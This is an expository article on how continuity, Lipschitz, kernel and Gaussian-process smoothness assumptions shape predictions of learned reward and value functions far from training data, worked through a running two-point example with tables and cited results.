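# How smoothness and continuity priors behave far from training data

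## What it means to be far from the data, and what smoothness assumes

A reward function scores a situation, an action or an answer by how good it is. Designers of robots, game-playing programs and chatbots often cannot write such a function down, so they fit one to examples, which may be scored situations, demonstrations, or pairs of answers where a person preferred one. A value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a state, discounted so that later rewards count for less. A Q-function gives the same sum from a state and a first action. Any method that fits these functions to examples needs a smoothness prior, which is an assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs or a built-in tendency to give them similar outputs. The choice of prior makes little difference close to plenty of examples but largely determines the output far from them.

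Optimisation is one reason learned rewards end up being applied far from their training examples. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions or answers, and the harder a developer trains it against a learned reward, the more often it may produce answers unlike any that people labelled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's output.

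New surroundings have the same effect without any optimisation. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robot learning, gives the example of demonstrations in which a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The intended rule is to keep liquids away from things that water damages, but "avoid laptops" fits the demonstrations equally well. If the robot is carrying a stapler instead, only the "avoid laptops" rule would keep it away from the laptop.

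Accuracy can drop sharply when the domain changes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), one reward model trained on a mathematics dataset scored 0.979 on held-out data of the same kind but 0.563 in a new domain, where guessing would score 0.5. Another model in the same comparison, trained on general chat data, improved from 0.646 to 0.720 after a change of domain, so whether a domain is new is a poor measure of how hard a prediction is.

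*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the training support as the region of inputs from which the training examples come, and extrapolation as prediction outside it. If g is the true function and f is the learned one, the extrapolation error is the average of a loss ℓ(f(x), g(x)) over some distribution of inputs x outside the support. The choice of distribution matters because, when a reward is being optimised, the policy determines which inputs outside the support occur.

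### Two data points, and why continuity does not settle a third

Suppose the reward depends on a single input x, and all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. Two noiseless observations show that the reward is 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 1. What is the reward at x = 3?

Suppose first that the only assumption is continuity, meaning that the true reward never jumps. Pick any number c. The function

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x + ((c − 2)/6) · x(x − 1)

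equals 0.2 at x = 0, 0.8 at x = 1, and c at x = 3. It is a polynomial, so it has derivatives of every order. The number c can be 0.9, −40 or a million, and the fit to the two observations is perfect each time.

Continuity alone does not determine a function's value at a new point, however many finite observations we have. Suppose a continuous function f passes through observations at x₁, …, xₙ, and we want it to take some other value c at a new point z. Let b(x) be the product of the squared distances from x to every xᵢ, divided by the value of that product at z, so that b is zero at every observed input and one at z. Then f(x) + (c − f(z)) · b(x) is continuous, passes through every observation, and equals c at z. Knowing that rewards lie between 0 and 1 only restricts c to that range, because clipping the function to [0, 1] keeps it continuous and doesn't change its values at the observed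 inputs or at z.

*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about value functions. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A state's value here is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching a target from it. In the paper's example, every state s at or above some width w always moves to s − w. A state below w goes to the target with probability f(s) and otherwise to a dead end. The value function therefore repeats every w, and if f is triangle-shaped, it has a finite maximum slope. Yet for any finite set of samples, one can choose w and f so that every sampled state has value 1, while the values in between remain unknown.

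So one has to know the value of the maximum slope, not just that it exists. Grover and colleagues compare this with the sampling theorem in signal processing, which says that regular samples determine a signal only if one already knows its highest frequency.

### Adding a rate of change, a kernel or a training procedure

The most direct extra assumption is the Lipschitz condition,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

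where d is a distance between inputs and the Lipschitz constant L is the largest change in output allowed per unit of that distance. Once L is known, each observation limits what the function can do at a new point, and the values that all the observations allow together form the Lipschitz interval. Grover and colleagues use its lower end: if a state has value at least l, then a state at distance d from it has value at least l − L·d. Far enough away this number drops below 0, and they replace it with 0, since no probability is negative. Such a bound is vacuous: true, but it excludes no value that the quantity could have taken anyway. The constant itself has to come from outside the data, through domain knowledge or a separate analysis of the system.

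A kernel k(x, x′) replaces the hard limit with a graded one. It is a function giving how strongly the outputs at two inputs are assumed to be related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where the lengthscale ℓ sets the distance over which the relation fades. It is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.61 at one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, stress that choosing a kernel implies choosing how smooth the functions are. The squared-exponential kernel goes with functions that have derivatives of every order, while the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), has a kink at x = x′ and goes with much rougher ones.

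A Gaussian process turns a kernel into a probability distribution over functions. It has a prior mean m, the value it predicts before it has seen data, and for any finite list of inputs the function values follow a joint normal distribution:

(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)) ~ N(m, K), with Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Conditioning a Gaussian process on observations gives another Gaussian process, whose mean is the prediction and whose standard deviation is the error bar. The same prediction can be derived without probability by choosing the smoothest function that passes through the data, with smoothness measured by the kernel.

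Neural networks arrive with neither an L nor a k attached. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, so on capacity alone it could do anything at all outside the training support. What narrows this down, Xu and colleagues argue, is training by gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly nudges the network's weights θ in the direction that reduces the error. The bridge from this procedure to kernels is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018):

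K(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x) · ∇θ f(x′).

The formula means that if one small gradient step corrects the prediction at x, the same step changes the prediction at x′ by an amount proportional to K(x, x′). For an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitesimal steps, the kernel K stays fixed throughout training, and training with squared loss is equivalent to regression with that kernel. The equivalence is approximate for real networks, which have finite width and are trained with finite steps.

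The neural tangent kernel need not fade with distance. One example is the kernel of a ReLU network, whose units output max(0, z), so that the whole network is piecewise linear. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives a recursion for this kernel that starts from the inner product of x and x′, which grows as the two inputs move away from the origin in the same direction. The squared-exponential kernel does fade with distance, so there is no reason to expect the two kernels to agree at x = 3.

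### A prediction, an error bar and a guarantee

A small error bar reliably indicates a small error only when many conditions hold, as Kanagawa and colleagues show.

A Gaussian process gives a standard deviation σ(x) at each input. For a fixed kernel, σ(x) depends on where the observations are but not on the observed rewards. Changing the second observation in the running example from 0.8 to 80 leaves the error bar at x = 3 unchanged. The 95% interval, the prediction plus or minus 1.96σ(x), contains the true value 95% of the time if the true function is a draw from the assumed process. Otherwise, someone has to tune the kernel to the observed values, by maximum likelihood or cross-validation, before the percentage means much.

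There is also a provable bound, and it uses the same σ(x). Write ĝ for the prediction and g for the true function, as before. Then

|g(x) − ĝ(x)| ≤ ‖g‖ₖ · σ(x).

Here ‖g‖ₖ is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel k. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps, Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the squared norm is the double sum Σ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The bound involves no probability and holds at every x for every function of finite norm. But computing it requires ‖g‖ₖ, and g is unknown. The data give a lower bound on ‖g‖ₖ, because the prediction ĝ has the smallest norm of all functions through the observations, but they give no upper bound. Similarly, the two observations show that the Lipschitz constant L is at least 0.6, but not that 0.6 is enough.

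The two readings of σ(x) also rest on incompatible assumptions. The 95% interval assumes that g is a draw from the process, while the bound assumes that g has finite RKHS norm. When the space of functions is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the kernels above, a draw has finite norm with probability zero. Quoting σ(x) as a guarantee therefore means replacing the first assumption with the second. The two models are still closely related, since Kanagawa and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, draws lie in a slightly larger space of slightly rougher functions.

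Other methods give less information. A Lipschitz condition alone guarantees a range of values but doesn't indicate which are more likely. A trained network by itself gives a prediction without an error bar or a bound.

### Measures of "far"

The simplest measure of how far a new input is from the data is its distance to the nearest training example. A more refined measure is the fill distance, which is the radius of the largest data-free hole in a ball around the new input. Kanagawa and colleagues review a theorem that bounds the predictive variance σ(x)² by a constant times h^(2s−d), where h is the fill distance, s describes the smoothness of the kernel and d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem applies only when h is already small, so it describes how quickly uncertainty shrinks as data fill in around a point but doesn't bound the uncertainty at a point with no data nearby.

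Another way to measure distance from the data is by how improbable an input is under the training distribution. This measure fits the definition of extrapolation best, but it requires estimating the distribution from the same training examples, and the estimate is least reliable where examples are few.

The geometric measure is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the examples. On a line, it is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual interpretation, that a model probably interpolates inside the hull and has to extrapolate outside it. The hull can differ from the support. If the training examples lie on a ring, the centre is inside the hull but outside the support, and one radius away from every example.

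The disagreement becomes drastic in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, even when it comes from the same distribution. The argument starts from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, that threshold is about eleven trillion examples.

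Real images do not lie uniformly in a ball, and a natural hope is that they occupy some thin, low-dimensional surface on which interpolation is easy. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with synthetic data on a curve with a single degree of freedom, and it did not help. What counts is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a curve can bend through many dimensions. Learned features did not rescue the hull either. They took the 512 features that a pretrained image network computes and kept a random few, with these results:

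| Share of test images inside the training hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion. He compressed the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images fell inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions can make points look enclosed when they are not. They ran the corners of a high-dimensional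 cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, through eight standard methods, and all eight produced this error. This objection weakens Bonnasse-Gahot's result but doesn't refute it, because none of the eight methods was an autoencoder and he checked that his compression kept what the classifier needed.

The two papers differ less in practice than their titles suggest. When images were compressed to 16 numbers each, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance as predictors of error. Distance to the nearest training example was the main predictor, and membership had no reliable effect. A point outside the hull but near an example was usually classified correctly, while a point inside the hull but far from every example was more likely to be misclassified. These were small networks on two image datasets, and one pairing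 of network and dataset broke the pattern for some distance measures. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) adds that test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels, so distance from the hull separates images that membership alone would group together.

If "extrapolation" means predicting outside the hull of the training examples, nearly every prediction an image classifier makes is extrapolation, including the good ones, so the term doesn't help identify unreliable predictions. Defining extrapolation by the support of the training distribution remains useful in any dimension, because a fresh draw from that distribution is inside the support however few examples there are. Distance to the nearest example is a practical substitute, once someone has chosen the features in which to measure it. In one dimension,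 all three are easy to check. The point x = 3 is outside both the support and the hull, and it is two units from the nearest observation, twice the gap between observations.

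## Lipschitz bounds: an interval that widens with distance

A known Lipschitz constant L turns each observation into two limits. If the reward at xᵢ is yᵢ, the reward at another input x is at most yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ) and at least yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ). The true function has to respect the limits from all observations at once, so only the lowest ceiling and the highest floor matter:

upper(x) = minᵢ [yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ)]

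lower(x) = maxᵢ [yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ)]

McShane and Whitney published this construction in 1934. The same assumptions allow no tighter limits, because the true reward function could be either one. Both limits pass through every observation, as long as no two observations differ by more than L times the distance between them, and neither changes faster than L. *A Computationally-Efficient Closed-Form $C^{s,1}$-Extension Formula* (2026) describes the upper limit as the largest L-Lipschitz function that agrees with all the measured values.

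Every value between the two limits is also possible, because any weighted average of the limits is itself L-Lipschitz and fits the data, as Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) point out in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*. The interval's width is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest example, because that example alone confines the reward to yᵢ ± L·d(x, xᵢ) and the other examples can only narrow that range.

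In the running example with L = 1, the observation of 0.8 at x = 1 gives 0.8 ± 0.1 at x = 1.1 and 0.8 ± 2 at x = 3. The observation of 0.2 at x = 0 gives 0.2 ± 1.1 and 0.2 ± 3, which exclude nothing further. Other values of L give other intervals:

| L | Interval at x = 1.1 | Interval at x = 3 | Vacuous for rewards in [0, 1] from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | [0.74, 0.86] | [−0.4, 2.0] | x ≈ 2.33 |
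| 1 | [0.7, 0.9] | [−1.2, 2.8] | x = 1.8 |
| 5 | [0.3, 1.3] | [−9.2, 10.8] | x = 1.16 |

The smallest Lipschitz constant that fits the data is L = 0.6. With this constant, the interval between the two observations shrinks to a straight line, leaving no uncertainty there, but at x = 3 it still covers everything from 0 to 1. So if rewards lie in [0, 1], no Lipschitz constant compatible with these data excludes any possible reward at x = 3.

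The midpoint of the interval can serve as a prediction, and choosing it minimises the worst-case error. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) build their predictor this way in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*. In the running example, the midpoint is 0.8 at every x above 1 for any admissible L, while the worst-case error grows by L for every unit of distance.

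Scoring errors can inflate L. If two examples lie 0.01 apart and noise alone makes their scores differ by 0.1, an exact fit needs L to be at least 10. Hong and colleagues also note that a function fitting noisy scores exactly is wrong somewhere by at least the largest scoring error. With Gaussian noise, that error grows without limit as the number of examples increases. They therefore average the scores of nearby examples before computing the two limits. Sanjuan and colleagues instead adjust all the scores together, balancing closeness to the data against a smaller L.

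A stronger smoothness assumption can give a wider interval far from the data. Suppose the measured slope at x = 1 is 0.6, and the slope changes by at most M = 1 per unit of x. The reward at distance d to the right of x = 1 is then 0.8 + 0.6d, give or take d²/2. At x = 1.1 the interval is 0.86 ± 0.005, twenty times tighter than the Lipschitz interval with L = 1. At x = 3 it is 2 ± 2, exactly as wide as the Lipschitz interval, and at x = 5 it is twice as wide.

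### The distance at which the bound becomes vacuous

Suppose that rewards lie between a and b. An observation yᵢ puts a useful ceiling on the reward only within a distance (b − yᵢ)/L, and a useful floor only within (yᵢ − a)/L. The whole interval is therefore vacuous at x when every example satisfies

d(x, xᵢ) ≥ max(yᵢ − a, b − yᵢ)/L.

For the observation of 0.8 with L = 1, the upper bound stops ruling out any rewards at x = 1.2, and the lower bound at x = 1.8. An observed reward at either end of the range [a, b] rules out some values up to a distance of (b − a)/L, while one in the middle does so only up to half that distance. Beyond (b − a)/L from every example, the data rule out no value in the range, whatever the observed rewards were.

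If a and b are unknown, a bounded input space gives a range. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, show that in a space of diameter D no reward can exceed the smallest observed reward by more than L·D. This helps cap a value function, but it cannot narrow the interval because it comes from the same L.

### From rewards to value functions

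A smooth reward doesn't guarantee a smooth value function, because two nearby starting points can lead to very different futures. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, work out when it does. Their result uses a discount factor γ, the weight below 1 that each further step of delay puts on a reward, and three Lipschitz constants:

- L_r is the largest change in reward per unit of distance between two state-action pairs, where that distance is the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions.
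- L_p is the largest change in the next state per unit of the same distance. If transitions are random, the change is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- L_π is the largest change in the policy's action per unit of distance between states.

Take two state-action pairs one unit apart. Their immediate rewards differ by at most L_r. The next states are at most L_p apart, and the policy's actions there at most L_π·L_p apart, so the next two pairs are at most L_p(1 + L_π) apart. Each step multiplies the possible difference in reward by this factor and by γ. Adding up all steps gives a geometric series, whose sum is the Lipschitz constant of the Q-function:

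L_Q = L_r / (1 − γ L_p (1 + L_π)), valid only if γ L_p (1 + L_π) < 1.

With γ = 0.9, L_p = 0.5 and L_π = 1, the product γL_p(1 + L_π) is 0.9 and L_Q is ten times L_r. If rewards lie in [0, 1], Q-values lie in [0, 10], so the range is also ten times as wide and the bound on Q-values stays informative over the same distance as the bound on rewards. That distance is shorter for Q-values when L_p(1 + L_π) exceeds 1. With the same γ, L_p = 1 and L_π = 0.1, L_Q is a hundred times L_r and the informative distance is a tenth of that for rewards.

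With L_p = 1 and L_π = 0.2, the product is 1.08, so the series diverges. The value still has a bound over a finite number of steps, but the constant is about 14 times L_r for ten steps and about 570 times L_r for fifty.

A finite L_Q also limits how quickly the best action can change with distance. Rachelson and Lagoudakis prove that if the best action in a state beats the second best by a margin Δ, it remains the best within a distance Δ/(2L_Q), because its value can fall and another action's can rise by at most L_Q per unit of distance. With L_Q = 10 and a margin of 0.5, that distance is 0.025.

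Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) call the condition "very demanding" in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*. It requires heavy discounting, dynamics that bring different states closer together under the same actions, or a policy that barely reacts to the state. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) likewise reports that Lipschitz continuity of the Q-function fails in many typical domains.

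Rachelson and Lagoudakis stress that when the condition fails, the value function may still be smooth, but this is no longer guaranteed. An example from Maran and colleagues shows that smoothness can be lost. The state is a number s between −1 and 1, there is only one action, the reward is s, and the next state is 1.15s, cut off at ±1. With γ = 0.75, the value function's slope at s = 0 is 7.27, exactly what the formula gives, so no general formula can give a tighter bound. Raising γ to 0.9, with the same rewards and dynamics, makes the product 1.035 and the slope at s = 0 infinite.

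Finer measurements can give a finite constant in some of these cases. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) separates the effects of the state and the action on the next state, L_p^s and L_p^a, and requires only γ(L_p^s + L_π L_p^a) < 1. If L_p^s = 1 and L_p^a = 0.4, the example with L_π = 0.2 gives 0.972 instead of 1.08, so a finite constant exists. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) replaces the worst single step with the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The value function is Lipschitz at a state if this rate is below −log γ, which for γ = 0.9 means that gaps grow by less than about 11% per step.

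A function that is not Lipschitz continuous may still be Hölder continuous, meaning that its values at two points a distance d apart differ by at most C·d^β, with an exponent β of at most 1. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) gives β = ln(1/γ)/ln K when the dynamics can multiply distances by K per step and K exceeds 1/γ. For the example with K = 1.15 and γ = 0.9, β is about 0.75, so moving ten times closer to a training example cuts the error bound by a factor of 5.6 instead of 10.

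### When the dynamics are learned too

Many systems plan with a learned model of how states change, and its errors feed into the value estimates. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the model's one-step prediction is never further than Δ from the truth in Wasserstein distance. Let K̄ be the smaller of two Lipschitz constants, that of the model and that of the true dynamics. After n steps the prediction is off by at most

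Δ · (1 + K̄ + K̄² + … + K̄ⁿ⁻¹).

With K̄ = 1 the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. With K̄ = 1.1 it can reach more than 1,100 times Δ after fifty. For a reward with Lipschitz constant K_R and a single fixed way of acting, the error in the value function is at most

γ K_R Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK̄)).

The published theorem requires K̄ to be below 1/2, although the series in its proof converges whenever γK̄ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, K_R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 for K̄ = 0.4 and 0.9 for K̄ = 1. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight when dynamics and rewards are linear.

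The theorem requires the one-step error to stay below Δ in every state, including states far from any in the training data. Fitting the training data well doesn't establish this, and neither does the bound, which only shows how one-step errors accumulate.

Asadi and colleagues also capped the weights of neural network models to limit their Lipschitz constants. They trained the models on 15,000 transitions of Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on 10,000 transitions of a pendulum task. They then trained policies inside the learned models and tested them in the real tasks. An intermediate cap worked best in both. This may be because a very smooth model can't represent the real dynamics, while a very steep one lets errors compound.

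### Where L comes from

All these bounds take their constants as given, but the largest slope between any two examples is only a lower limit on L.

The periodic value function of Grover and colleagues shows how wrong an estimate of L from observed slopes can be. When every sample sits on a peak, all observed slopes are zero. The estimate is then L = 0, and the interval contains only the value 1 everywhere, although the true value half a period from a sample may be 0. Halving the period keeps the samples on peaks and doubles the true constant without changing any observation.

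Overestimating L makes the interval wider than necessary but still correct, while underestimating it can make the interval narrow and wrong. Safe exploration algorithms that rely on a Lipschitz constant have the same problem. A reward with a sharp edge also needs a very large L, and how large depends on how distance is measured.

A designer can defend a value of L in a few situations, most clearly when it follows from known equations, for instance when physics limits how much a small change in a robot's position can alter what happens next. Grover and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics may be easier to check than that of the value function, and in their setting a constant for the dynamics implies one for the value function.

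Another defence is to assume a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most M per unit, then between two neighbouring samples a distance h apart on a line, the true slope can exceed the observed one by at most M·h. Estimating L from observed slopes is then sound for closely spaced samples. But this requires knowing M instead of L, and outside the sampled region the possible excess again grows with distance.

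As samples fill a region, the largest observed slope approaches the true Lipschitz constant for that region. Grover and colleagues describe algorithms that don't need to know the constant. They keep raising internal parameters until these exceed the limit that the constant implies. From then on their answers are correct, but no one can bound the error at a given moment without knowing the constant. A constant learned inside a region also need not hold outside it. Using it there is extrapolation, because it assumes that the function is no steeper beyond the data than within them.

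Rachelson and Lagoudakis say that computing L_Q may be a "crucial bottleneck" and suggest that an upper bound obtained directly from the Q-function would probably work better in practice than their formula. Adamczyk and colleagues, who also expect the condition on γ to be hard to meet, suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant of the neural network that represents the Q-function. The network's known weights determine this constant, but it only limits how fast the network's output can change, and the true values may change faster.

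The same distinction applies when developers force a learned reward to be smooth. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a method in which one network learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations while a policy trains against it. In their experiments, the method learned nothing unless they penalised steep slopes in the learned reward. They also discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which regularisers that don't explicitly target slopes, such as dropout, often did about as well. These results are good evidence that smooth learned rewards make training more stable, but they don't show whether the expert's real preferences are equally smooth.

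### How many examples it takes to stay close

The interval's width depends on the distance to the nearest example, so one could try to keep it narrow by placing examples close enough together that no input is far from one. If every input is within distance r of some example, the examples form an r-net, and the size of the smallest r-net is the covering number. For inputs with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, each example covers a cube of side 2r. The covering number is then (1/(2r))^d, with 1/(2r) rounded up to a whole number.

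Suppose L = 1 and the error must be at most 0.1 everywhere, so r = 0.1. This takes 5 examples in one dimension, 25 in two, almost ten million in ten, and about 95 trillion in twenty. Halving the permitted error multiplies the count by 2^d, which is about a thousand in ten dimensions. If the function is only Hölder continuous with β = 0.75, the count grows as the inverse error to the power 4d/3 instead of d.

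These figures assume exact scores and ideal placement. For noisy scores, Hong and colleagues prove that about ε^−(d+2) examples are enough to bring the error near ε everywhere. In *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024) need a batch of about ε^−d · log(1/δ) random examples to find the extremes of a Lipschitz function to within ε with probability 1 − δ, and they note that the constant this requires is "not readily available". *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) analyses an algorithm that learns Q-values from experience, using nearby visited states to estimate them. In a well-behaved problem explored by random actions, the algorithm needs about ε^−(d+3) samples, and the paper argues that a dependence of at least ε^−(d+2) is unavoidable.

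The relevant d is the dimension of the set that inputs occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, 50 examples are enough to put every point on a curve of length 10 within 0.1 of an example, even if the curve lies in a 100-dimensional space. Low-dimensional structure therefore helps with coverage, although Balestriero and colleagues found that it does not bring new points inside the convex hull of the training data.

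Coverage improves the bound only where someone can collect examples. Adding a million noiseless observations between x = 0 and x = 1 to the running example, all consistent with L = 1, would leave the interval at x = 3 unchanged at [−1.2, 2.8], because no point between 0 and 1 can give a tighter limit there than the observation at x = 1 already does.

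## Gaussian processes: a return to the prior mean

With L = 1, the Lipschitz condition allows any reward between −1.2 and 2.8 at x = 3. A Gaussian process fitted to the same two observations gives a single prediction there. If its kernel decays with distance, that prediction depends mostly on the prior mean, which the modeller picks before seeing any data.

Suppose there are n noiseless observations yᵢ at inputs xᵢ. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each observed input, and m(x) the prior mean. The prediction μ(x) and its variance σ(x)² are

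μ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x),

where y − m lists the differences between the observations and the prior mean at the observed inputs.

The product K⁻¹(y − m) is a list of numbers α₁, …, αₙ that don't depend on x, so the prediction is m(x) + Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Each observation adds a kernel-shaped bump to the prior mean, centred on its own input. If the kernel decays with distance, every bump fades as x moves away from the data, and the prediction returns to m(x). The variance returns to its prior value k(x, x) even faster, because the term that reduces it consists of products of two kernel values.

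In the running example, take the squared-exponential kernel (also called the Gaussian kernel) with lengthscale 1 and prior variance 1. With a prior mean of 0, the two coefficients are −0.45 for the observation at x = 0 and 1.07 for the one at x = 1. The kernel values between those inputs and x = 3 are 0.011 and 0.135, so the prediction is −0.45 · 0.011 + 1.07 · 0.135 ≈ 0.14. Other prior means give other predictions:

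| Input | Prior mean −1 | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| x = 2 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| x = 3 | −0.77 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| x = 5 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For a constant prior mean m, the prediction at x = 3 is 0.14 + 0.91m. Raising m by 1 therefore raises the prediction by 0.91, while raising the observation at x = 1 by 1 raises it by only 0.20. The standard deviation levels off at 1 because the modeller set the prior variance to 1. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* contrasts this with ordinary linear regression, where the error bars keep growing with distance. It concludes that far extrapolations from a Gaussian process are still untrustworthy but at least behave predictably.

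The prior mean also affects which input has the highest predicted reward. With a prior mean of 0, the maximum is 0.83 at x ≈ 1.25, close to the better observation. With a prior mean of 0.5, the maximum is 0.93 at x ≈ 1.55, and with a prior mean of 1, it is 1.13 near x = 2. A system that picks the input with the highest prediction therefore moves further from the data when the modeller sets a higher prior mean.

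### How quickly different kernels return

Matérn kernels are the usual alternative to the Gaussian kernel. They have an extra parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are. With r for the distance between two inputs, the kernel for ν = 1/2 is exp(−r/ℓ), the Laplace kernel, and the one for ν = 3/2 is (1 + √3r/ℓ) exp(−√3r/ℓ). They decay as follows:

| Distance in lengthscales | Gaussian | Matérn-3/2 | Matérn-1/2 |
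|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 |

All three kernels happen to be about 0.14 at a distance of two lengthscales, so with a prior mean of 0 they give similar predictions at x = 3 (0.14, 0.12 and 0.11). Beyond that distance, the Gaussian kernel decays by far the fastest, so one might expect its predictions to return to the prior mean soonest.

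Many observations can keep the uncertainty from returning to its prior level outside the data, depending on the kernel. Suppose the number of equally spaced, noiseless observations between x = 0 and x = 1 increases from two to 11. With the Gaussian kernel, the standard deviation at x = 3 drops from 0.99 to 0.22, and with 21 observations it drops to about 0.001. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel, it never falls below 0.98, however many observations there are in that interval. With the Matérn-1/2 kernel, it stays at 0.99, because only the observation at x = 1 affects predictions to its right.

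Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, trace this behaviour to the kernel's assumption that the unknown function is analytic, which means that its values in any small neighbourhood determine it everywhere. Twenty-one exact values at points between 0 and 1 therefore nearly determine the value at x = 3. In their example, the observations form a grid on the square [1, 2]² and the lengthscale is 2. With the Gaussian kernel, the variance is practically zero throughout the neighbouring square [0, 1]², which contains no observations except at the shared corner, whereas with Matérn kernels it rises quickly outside the grid.

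Karvonen and Oates consider the analyticity assumption "rarely, if ever, true" and recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as a default. They grant that the Gaussian kernel often works well in practice. It looks less extreme in practice partly because the matrix K becomes almost impossible to invert numerically, so software commonly adds a small noise term. The noise term raises the variance again, by an amount that depends more on numerical convenience than on the reward.

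### Kernels that do not return

The argument for reversion applies only to kernels that decay with distance. The linear kernel 1 + xx′ grows instead, and a Gaussian process with this kernel models the function as the prior mean plus a straight line. If the prior mean is constant, the two observations determine the line, so the prediction at x = 3 is 2.0 with a standard deviation of zero.

A periodic kernel gives different predictions with the same certainty. With a period of 2, the input x = 3 is equivalent to x = 1, so the prediction is 0.8. With a period of 3, it is equivalent to x = 0, so the prediction is 0.2. The standard deviation is zero in both cases because the assumed period makes x = 3 equivalent to an input with an observed reward.

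Such kernels are useful when a modeller knows that the function has a trend or a cycle. But people may not be able to tell from the prior alone how much the choice of kernel matters. In *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) searched for kernels that would reverse a decision while producing random functions that look interchangeable with those of the original kernel. They found such kernels in applications including forecasts of carbon dioxide levels and alarms about hospital patients' heart rates.

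### Long lengthscales and the flat limit

A decaying kernel fades according to the distance measured in lengthscales, so with a longer lengthscale the prediction returns to the prior mean only further from the data. With the Gaussian kernel, the predictions at x = 3 depend on the lengthscale as follows:

| Lengthscale | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean −1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
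| 1 | 0.14 | −0.77 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 1.91 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

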